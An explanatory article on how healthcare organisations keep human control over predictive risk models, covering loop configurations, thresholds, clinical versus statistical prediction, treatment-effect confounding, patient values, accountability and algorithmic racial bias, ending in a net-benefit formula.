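# Human control of predictive analytics in healthcare organisations

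## Predictions, decisions and forms of human control

Predictive analytics in healthcare uses recorded data to estimate something not yet known about a patient or a service, such as whether a patient on a ward will get worse tonight, whether a discharged patient will be back in hospital within a month, or how many people will miss their clinic appointments. The programs that produce these estimates are called predictive models. Some are statistical formulas or points systems that hospitals have had for decades. Others come from machine learning, in which software derives the formula from large numbers of past cases.

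Human control concerns what happens after a model produces an estimate. A person or software must decide whether to act on it, for example with a phone call, a blood test or a change of bed. Organisations differ in how much of this decision they leave to people.

Most American hospitals now use predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 American Hospital Association survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI. On a separate question about uses, 70% reported predicting inpatients' health course or risks, 59% identifying high-risk outpatients, 53% scheduling and 53% billing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, reported 71% adoption for 2024, but they counted only models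 built into the electronic health record and excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", so the lower 2025 figure does not show a decline. In the 2024 data, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. These figures show how many hospitals use predictive models, but not who has the final say over the models' output, and they exclude insurers.

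### From vital signs to a number

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 70, had bowel surgery two days ago and is now on a general ward, where a model assesses her risk of deterioration every hour. The software reads her latest breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness from her electronic record. It then calculates a risk score, which is the estimated probability that she will need intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. Her score is 3% at two o'clock, 4% at three and 11% at four.

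Many risk scores used in practice are not probabilities. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, which two hospitals used to convert a single set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. One badly abnormal vital sign can raise the score to a level that calls for a response, as can several that are abnormal to varying degrees. Staff also record increased pain and urine output, but neither enters the calculation. The inputs to NEWS2, the standard early-warning score for adults across NHS England, are also limited. Its designers chose them by expert opinion and, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out, left out age, frailty and laboratory results. The woman of 70 would therefore get the same NEWS2 score as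 a fit 25-year-old with identical observations.

A threshold is the score at which software raises an alert or starts an action. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* gives the official alarm thresholds for two scores. The threshold is 6 for an early-warning score that staff calculate at intervals, and 3 for a commercial index that software recalculates every minute from the patient's monitor. A score of 3 on that index predicts critical instability within six hours.

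Several measures describe how well a model and its threshold perform. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients who stay well that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it is the measure a nurse notices during a shift. Calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match how often patients deteriorate. If a well-calibrated model gives an 11% risk 100 times, deterioration follows about 11 times.

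A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* compared 38 ward patients who deteriorated with 867 who did not. The system had high sensitivity, but a single alert had lower specificity. When so few patients deteriorate, false alerts can outnumber correct ones.

### What the score leaves open

At four o'clock the woman's score is 11%. A doctor could repeat the observations in fifteen minutes, order blood tests, start antibiotics, ask the intensive care team to see her, or do nothing because she has just walked the corridor with a physiotherapist and her heart rate will settle. If she has asked for comfort care only, a transfer to intensive care would be wrong whether her score was 11% or 60%. The choice depends on facts that were not in the model's input, on what she wants, on whether a bed is free,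 and on how much harm an unnecessary intervention would do.

The score estimates how likely the patient is to deteriorate, but the doctor also needs to know how much a particular treatment would reduce that likelihood, which the score does not estimate. A patient at very high risk may not benefit from any available treatment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for evaluation. A hospital can check a model's accuracy by logging its scores without showing them to staff. To learn whether acting on the scores helps patients, it has to study the whole workflow, ideally in a randomised trial.

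Hospitals usually use a protocol to link scores to actions. In the Queensland system, a low score leads to more frequent observations and the highest to an immediate call for the medical emergency team. People wrote those rules and could have written others for the same scores. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the ward example, "11%" is a prediction, "call a doctor within half an hour" is a recommendation, the doctor's choice to order blood tests is a decision, and the nurse executes that decision by drawing the blood. The distinction is useful because software can take over any of these steps without taking over the rest.

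### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for who does what come from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces "in the loop" to diagrams of machines in which a sensor drives an actuator and an engineer then adds a person to the circuit. The phrase has since lost much of its meaning because people use it for almost any arrangement with a person somewhere nearby. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose recovering that meaning by looking at cause and effect. In practice, applying their test means asking what happens if the person does nothing.

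With a human in the loop, a person must approve each case before anything is done. Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate. The standard healthcare example, which Poursoltan and colleagues also use, is a deterioration alert that a clinician reviews before any test or treatment. Software of this kind, which gives a clinician information or advice about a patient's care, is called clinical decision support.

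With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a model that starts a standard outreach or triage procedure by itself, while clinical staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. A small design change can shift a person from being in the loop to being on it. For example, a doctor is in the loop if software needs her approval to order a blood test, but on the loop if it will place the order in ten minutes unless she cancels.

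AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, uses the term "human out of the loop" for systems that both decide and act without human review. An everyday example would be a system that automatically sends an extra text message to every patient with a high predicted chance of missing an appointment. Poursoltan and colleagues call this configuration "automated", and their illustrative example is a model that starts a predefined, low-risk action. They still expect the system to pass certain cases to staff under rules that the organisation has set beforehand, and they reject the idea that more automation is the natural end point.

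The term "on the loop" covers both a person who can still stop an action and a person who reads about it the next morning. Baum and Laux separate the two because the later reviewer can change how the system treats future patients but cannot undo the decision already made. Poursoltan and colleagues centre their definition on review after the action, so they have to ask whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. A delay hardly matters when the error is an unnecessary phone call, but it might when the error is in a drug dose.

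The other complication is that a label fits a particular decision but seldom a whole system. On the invented ward, software can page the emergency team without anyone's approval, but every treatment still requires a doctor, so she is in the loop for treatment but not for paging. She is also out of the loop for patients whose scores stay below the threshold, because she gets no alert about them, though she or a nurse may still notice that something is wrong and act.

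### Authority on paper and control in practice

A hospital can put a human in the loop by requiring a signature. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate, "however routine" it has become, because nothing happens without it. They also hold that oversight is effective only if the person in that position has the capacity, information and authority to use it.

Formal authority is the right, under law or the organisation's own rules, to accept, change or reject what a model suggests. Practical ability to do so in time requires a chance to review the case, access to the facts, enough understanding of the model to question it, and a working way to stop or change the action. Final control, as the term is used from here on, requires both authority and ability. For example, a doctor who must sign forty automated discharge-risk ratings at the end of a shift, each a single line without the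 underlying data, has the authority but lacks final control because she could hardly catch a mistake. A software analyst in the same hospital who can easily change the alert threshold also lacks final control if he has no mandate to set clinical policy.

Sources disagree about how often real oversight resembles the forty signatures. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* warn that "a clinician reviews the output" works as a safeguard only if clinicians can understand the system and use it properly, and clinicians have years of medical training but none in computation. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag) often reduce review to cursory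 approval, "symbolic rather than substantive". This is an argued opinion, not a measurement. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) are far more favourable in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, concluding that clinicians who validate, refine or override a model's output do better than either clinicians or automated systems alone. Their paper is a narrative review with no pooled figures, so it cannot show how large or dependable the advantage is. The two positions may be compatible, since review could work only where staff have the time and information for it.

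Routine records of how often clinicians accept a model's scores do not show whether they rely on the model appropriately. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when clinicians nearly always act in line with the scores, they may be relying sensibly on a good tool or too much on a poor one.

### Where people exercise control

The doctor who answers the alert is the most visible person with control over a model, but she acts late in the process. AMIA divides human involvement into four "loops": design, governance (which tools the organisation deploys, and on what evidence), clinical use, and learning after deployment. In the case of the woman on the ward, these loops include six points at which people can change the outcome.

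1. Choosing what to predict. "Deterioration" can mean transfer to intensive care or death. It can also mean no more than a score crossing a line: *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* defined its onset by the two alarm points themselves. The designers' choice settles which patients the model is looking for.

2. Setting the threshold. A hospital can run the model silently first and count how many alerts each candidate threshold would produce. Baum and Laux call influence of this sort "anticipatory", because the person shapes a whole class of future cases without seeing any of them. Whoever sets the threshold also decides which patients no clinician will hear about from the model.

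3. Receiving the alert. Managers and designers decide who gets it, on which device and with how much explanation. An alert that goes to a surgeon in the middle of an operation gives her formal responsibility and very little else.

4. Deciding. The clinician accepts the suggestion, modifies it or overrides it, an override being any human decision that departs from the model's output.

5. Recording disagreement. If the doctor notes that she left the patient alone and why, the hospital can later compare her reason with what happened. Poursoltan and colleagues list overrides and rejections among the data that a hospital can use to refine an alert, its threshold or the response to it.

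6. Switching the model off. Patients, equipment and practice change after deployment, and a model can lose accuracy as they do, a problem known as drift. Someone then has to be able to recalibrate the model, restrict it or withdraw it.

The last of these depends on someone monitoring the model. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after deployment, but only 58% did so for most or all of them. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluation. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%), and 41% named IT staff. Accountability for evaluating a model does not necessarily include the power to withdraw it, so a hospital with several accountable bodies may still have to work out which of them can turn the model off outside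 working hours.

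## The arguments for leaving the final decision to people

Giving a clinician final control over a model takes time, and it allows her mistakes as well as her knowledge to affect the decision. People usually defend it on four grounds: the clinician may know facts that the model lacks, a prediction does not show what a treatment would change, the right choice depends on what the patient wants, and someone has to answer for the decision. All four justify some human control, but they differ in how much they justify and who should have it.

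### Facts the model does not have

The oldest argument comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg would rightly ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have included them in it.

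In a hospital, the argument is that a model uses only the inputs its designers chose, and a clinician sometimes knows something else that changes the probability a great deal, so the clinician should be able to overrule the model. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward scores 11% only because the sensor on her finger has slipped and is recording a falsely low oxygen saturation. A nurse at the bedside can see that the sensor has slipped, information that is not among the model's inputs.

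Gaps in medical records can be hard to spot. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The dataset gave 91% of them a heart rate of 0, a code that meant the rate was either assumed to be normal or not measured. These two cases look identical in the records used to train a model, but a doctor can find out a patient's actual heart rate by taking their pulse.

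Some critics of statistical prediction went further than the broken-leg argument. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a plain fallacy to infer from an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that the individual may differ from the group in ways that matter. But someone who must decide about hundreds of such people, and knows nothing else about them, will make the fewest mistakes by predicting that each will reoffend. The broken-leg argument is harder to dismiss because it applies only when there is a particular extra fact about the individual.

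Meehl did not offer the broken leg as a general defence of clinical judgement. His book reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical methods, and the statistical methods did at least as well in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled a much larger set of studies on health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which combines the data by a fixed rule or formula, was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians often matched the formula but seldom beat it by much.

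These comparisons set a clinician against a formula. They do not directly test the arrangement that the broken-leg argument defends, in which a clinician sees the formula's answer and occasionally corrects it. Still, if clinicians often had decisive extra facts and used them well, they should have outperformed the formula in more of the comparisons.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer came closer to a direct test in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to estimate emergency patients' risk of a heart attack, then looked for cases in which doctors' testing decisions did not fit the estimates. A doctor who sends a high-risk patient home untested may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something reassuring that was not in the record. The patient's later health helps to show which. High-risk patients whom doctors had not tested went on to suffer serious events, including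 deaths, while low-risk patients whom they had tested did not benefit. So doctors were testing both too much and too little, and information missing from the record could not explain it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

It is hard to improve on a decent model by overriding it. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time. Every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the clinician picks out cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time. A clinician can easily identify such a case from a broken leg, but probably not from a general feeling that the patient looks fine. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine. If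 a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted test, a doctor can reasonably order a test on a weaker suspicion than she would need to cancel one.

Fairly specific kinds of fact justify overriding a model's prediction. An input may be wrong, such as a reading from a slipped sensor or a result filed under the wrong name. Something may have happened since the last update, such as a fall or a new drug. The patient may have a rare condition or otherwise differ from the patients in the training data. In each case the clinician can name the fact and explain why it should change the probability. The research gives little support to overriding the model when the clinician has the same facts and simply weighs them differently.

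Designers sometimes leave out information that matters in many cases. The NHS score NEWS2 omits frailty, for example, so a nurse who knows that a patient is frail has good reason to worry more than the score alone would warrant. But if nurses are regularly right to override the score for this reason, the hospital would do better to add frailty to the model. Staff impressions can also be added. Some of the early formulas that beat clinicians used clinicians' own impressions as inputs, and nurses' concern about a patient can itself predict deterioration. A hospital can value what staff notice without assuming that they are the best at combining it with other information.

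### A prediction is not the effect of a treatment

Even if a model has all the relevant facts and its probabilities are correct, its score does not show how much a treatment would help, because the score reflects the care that similar patients received in the past. The score alone is therefore not enough to decide on treatment, and someone who understands this limitation has to make the decision.

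Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Its researchers compared several kinds of model, including neural networks, which are accurate but hard to interpret, and a system that produced readable rules. One of those rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

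The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually admitted them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on hospital records would estimate an asthma patient's risk at about 5%, well below the average. That estimate is accurate for patients who receive the usual care, but if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would lose that care and their risk would rise to 20%.

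The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that they could not see. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network could rate them low-risk and recommend sending them home.

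The worry turned out to be reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable type of model to one of the project's datasets. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, perhaps because they too received earlier and more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease. According to that paper, the 1990s networks had probably learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns too, but nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

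Whether such a model needs repair depends on its use. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer can use the 5% to forecast deaths under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know about the 20%.

Accuracy checks after deployment may not reveal the harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients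 with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would gain from it.

This example again uses invented numbers. With radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours are alive at six months. Without it, the figures are 70% and 25%. Before the model is introduced, everyone is treated and the gap between the groups is 30 percentage points. Afterwards, only patients with slow-growing tumours are treated and the gap is 45 points. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and if the groups are the same size, its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.73. A manager who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the deployment had gone well, although 15 more patients in every 100 with fast-growing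 tumours now die within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. As a real example of scores being used to withhold treatment, they cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions could arise with ordinary treatment effects, and even when the treatment helped both groups to a similar degree.

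The cancer centre would have seen a warning if it had checked calibration, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% now survive. But a useful model can lose calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if treatment decisions have not changed, or have changed only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. On the surgical ward, suppose 100 patients have a score of 11%, the team responds early, and only six deteriorate. The model looks too pessimistic because staff acted on it successfully, and a hospital that judged it on accuracy alone might switch it off.

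The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the results show what can happen but not how often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, like Poursoltan and colleagues, recommend testing a model in a randomised trial in which only some clinicians have access to it.

These examples support a doctor's final say over each case less than they first seem to. In the radiotherapy example, people choose the harmful policy, and a doctor could approve every decision under it without noticing anything wrong. Doctors also learn from past patients whose treatment affected their outcomes, so they can misjudge a treatment for the same reason a model does. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the problem by reading a rule before anyone had used the models on patients.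 A doctor at the bedside would probably question a low score for an asthma patient, because she knows asthma is dangerous, but she would be less likely to catch the chest-pain pattern, which the researchers missed.

Researchers can also build models that estimate a treatment's effect, as van Amsterdam and colleagues advise when the aim is to improve treatment decisions. The distinction between risk and effect is therefore mainly a reason for people to control what a model predicts, which decisions it informs, and how the hospital evaluates it. It is also a reason to let clinicians make the final decision for a patient, but only when they know something about the treatment's effect that the model does not take into account.

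### What the patient wants

Even when the estimate of a treatment's effect is correct, two patients who understand it can reasonably make different choices. Suppose both have had surgery for the same cancer, and each has a 20% chance that it will return within five years. Chemotherapy would lower that to 15%, but it would also cause months of exhaustion and carry a small risk of permanent numbness in the fingers. One patient has young children and wants any reduction she can get. The other repairs watches for a living and would rather accept the higher chance of the cancer returning than risk losing feeling in his fingers.

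According to the argument from values, a person has to make the final choice because the best decision depends on how a person weighs the possible outcomes, and probability estimates don't include those weights. This also applies to choices that look technical. For example, a hospital that sets a low alert threshold has decided that it would rather disturb many patients than miss one. Few patients would object to an extra blood-pressure reading for that reason, but they may disagree a great deal about surgery or intensive care.

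A critic could reply that preferences are also facts, which software can collect. A program could present the watch repairer with questions about his work, fears and plans, then recommend the option that fits his answers. It might give him more time than an oncologist with ten minutes to spare. A doctor's signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone asked the patient what he wanted. A doctor who overrides a model because she would want the chemotherapy herself replaces her patient's values with her own.

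This reply weakens the case for giving doctors the last word much more than the case for giving it to patients. People facing a serious decision may not have settled preferences for a program to collect. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) draws on philosophical work about choices that change the person who makes them, and argues that an estimate of a health outcome cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives with it. Somebody who has never had a stoma or spent weeks on a ventilator can learn the odds of each and still not know how they would feel about it. A doctor cannot know this for the patient either, but she can explain, wait, and come back to the question, and the patient can change their mind.

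In a survey of 5,330 American adults by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, published in November 2026, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change or override them (HealthDay, 2026). Only 9% favoured AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review. In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could override. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes patients as more open to AI than their clinicians assume, provided that a human oversees it.

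The answers about specific tasks are more revealing:

| Arrangement | Comfortable for medical images | Comfortable for medication decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, doctor can override | 53% | 49% |
| Doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI decides, no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

People were about equally comfortable with a doctor who decides with AI's help and a doctor who can overrule an AI decision. Their comfort fell sharply only when no doctor was involved. This gives some support to keeping a human on the loop (able to overrule the AI) as well as in the loop (making the decision). But respondents presumably pictured a doctor who would notice an error and have time to correct it, and the survey does not show how they would feel about one who signs forty results at the end of a shift.

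Other polls found less support for AI. *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, from CBS News, reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Lindell's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports an Ohio State University poll in which 42% of adults were open to AI in their own care in 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The questions differ, and Gallup's explicitly promised an override, which may explain part of the gap. The 56% figure may therefore not be a stable measure of public acceptance. The sharp drop between reviewed and unreviewed AI is better evidence because it comes from a single survey.

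These polls show that many people want a say that they do not think they have. The Pew Research Center found that 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. A hospital could keep a doctor in charge of every decision and still give patients no say over whether AI is used. None of the polls shows that human review makes care safer.

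### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision harms a patient, she or her family can reasonably ask why it was made and who is responsible. Software can produce an explanation of its output, but it cannot sincerely apologise, lose a licence or pay compensation. So if every consequential medical decision needs someone who can answer for it, a person should make the decision. The World Health Organization takes a similar position in its principle of human autonomy, which Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, quotes as requiring that "the final decision should remain with humans".

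*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) objects that leaving the final decision to doctors moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to them. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. And if the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and she may be liable.

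The endocrinologist has formal authority to accept or override the tool's recommendation, but overriding it means far more work and worry for her. An unnecessary biopsy will probably look like caution, while a mistaken override will be attributed to her. This gives her a reason to accept the tool's output even when her own judgement is better. The extra work and worry exist whether or not a court would hold her liable, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

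Toro-Tobon and colleagues also doubt that clinicians can review AI outputs reliably. American, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review these outputs before anyone acts on them. This assumes that busy clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems they cannot inspect. Experiments on automation bias test that assumption directly. If it is false, making clinicians responsible determines in advance who will be blamed for errors but does not make patients safer.

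The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, though they may have had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the control-room operators although an indicator light had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed.

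In healthcare the person closest to an error is usually a doctor or nurse, but others may have contributed to it. Gitau asks whether responsibility lies with the clinician who did not examine a recommendation closely enough, the developer whose model was predictably overconfident, or the institution that introduced it without proper safeguards, and finds no settled answer in law or ethics. The line between developer and hospital is not always clear. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores that no regulator has reviewed. The hospital may then be both the developer and the doctor's employer, leaving her no outside developer to complain to about the model.

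Someone must still answer for decisions, but the criticism shows that people should be responsible for what they control. A doctor can fairly answer for a decision that she had the time, information and power to change. The people who selected the model, set its threshold and decided how many alerts each doctor must handle should answer for those choices. On this view, a clinic can run some automated processes without anyone approving each case. If a patient wants to know why she received three text messages about one appointment, the manager who approved the reminder system can explain it. But if the decision is to withhold radiotherapy, the patient is entitled to hear why it applies to her, and a manager who can only describe the general policy cannot explain that.

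### If the model reasons better than the doctor

All four arguments become harder to defend as models improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites studies in which AI systems alone did better on complex medical reasoning tasks than doctors who had access to the same systems. The systems were large language models, the technology behind chatbots, not the risk scores used on hospital wards. The results still challenge complementarity, the idea that a person and a model together do better than either alone, which medical informatics has long treated as close to a law. If a doctor's input makes the answer worse, leaving the final decision to the doctor has to be justified on grounds other than accuracy.

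Such studies have limits. The article compares the tasks to licensing examinations, which isolate a reasoning problem from the rest of clinical practice. Many of the doctors had never used an advanced generative system, so some might do better with training. A written case also comes with the relevant facts already collected, while staff on a ward have to collect them, for example by noticing that a sensor has slipped.

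The argument that clinicians have information the model lacks is the most vulnerable to improvements in the models. As a model's inputs improve, fewer facts are known only to the clinician, and as its accuracy improves, it becomes harder for her to find the cases in which it is probably wrong. Clinicians will still sometimes know an unusual fact that invalidates a prediction, but less often, and a hospital might handle these cases by asking staff to report such facts rather than approve every output.

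The argument based on the difference between risk and treatment effect holds however accurate a risk model is. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models available, and the imaginary cancer centre's model scored better after it had started to do harm. A model that estimates what each treatment would change, and that has improved patients' outcomes in randomised trials, could weaken the argument. Even then, people would have to choose the outcomes and run the trials.

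The argument from values still holds almost entirely, though it protects the patient's choice rather than the doctor's. Even with a perfect forecast, the decision about his hands would still belong to the watch repairer. The argument from responsibility also holds, but in a different form. As models get better, a doctor who wrongly overrides one will find it harder to defend herself, so the pressure on the endocrinologist will grow. It will then matter more that the organisation answers for the model and doesn't hold her responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

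## How a risk score becomes an alert

Before a nurse receives an alert, other people have decided what the model predicts and how high a risk score must be to trigger one. These two decisions determine how much staff time false alerts take.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive and places are limited, so health systems use models to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these models at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme. For patients with scores between the 55th and 97th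 percentiles, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

The programme existed to help sick people, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. The developers chose cost because sicker patients usually cost more and insurance claims record costs well. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own behaviour may all reduce the care that Black patients receive. So although the model predicted costs correctly, it gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

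A hospital that checked the model's calibration against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the problem.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which are not known when a risk score is calculated, so a better model would produce a smaller increase. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7%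 under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less accurate about cost, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have produced 26.9%. Doctors who consider one patient at a time could hardly notice a pattern that appears only across thousands.

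The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Government Technology reports that on 25 October 2019 two senior New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the model in the study. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, which was true but not in dispute. In 2020, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked a federal health research agency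 to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in healthcare.

### Deriving the threshold

Once a model has a suitable target, someone must set its threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Suppose a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. If the software raises an alert, there is a probability of 1 − p that she was going to be fine, in which case the hospital bears the cost of a false alarm, C_FP. If the software raises no alert, there is a probability of p that she deteriorates without warning, at a cost of C_FN. The average cost of alerting is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP, and the average cost of not alerting is p × C_FN. Alerting is the better choice when

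(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a hospital considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it should alert staff at any probability above 1/20, or 5%. If it considers a missed case nine times as bad, the break-even probability is 10%, and at four times as bad it is 20%. The woman on the surgical ward, with her 11% risk, would trigger an alert under the first two policies but not the third. Clinicians and managers have to choose the right ratio, because the model's data do not contain it. They must weigh the effects of false alarms, such as lost staff time, broken sleep and unnecessary antibiotics, against the harm to patients whom staff reach too late.

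C_FN covers only the harm that an alert would have prevented, so it is easy to overestimate. If a nurse would have noticed the problem anyway, or if no treatment would have helped, a missing alert does little harm, however ill the patient becomes. A hospital therefore needs some idea of how well its response to alerts works before it can set a sensible threshold.

The rule also requires the score to be a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from the model they tested did not mean a 60% risk. When a score is not a probability, a hospital has to use its own past patients to count how many true and false alerts each possible threshold would have produced.

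### Net benefit and a worked example

Net benefit turns those counts into a single figure by using the same ratio of costs. It is the number of true alerts minus a penalty for the false ones, divided by the number of patients:

net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × (C_FP / C_FN)

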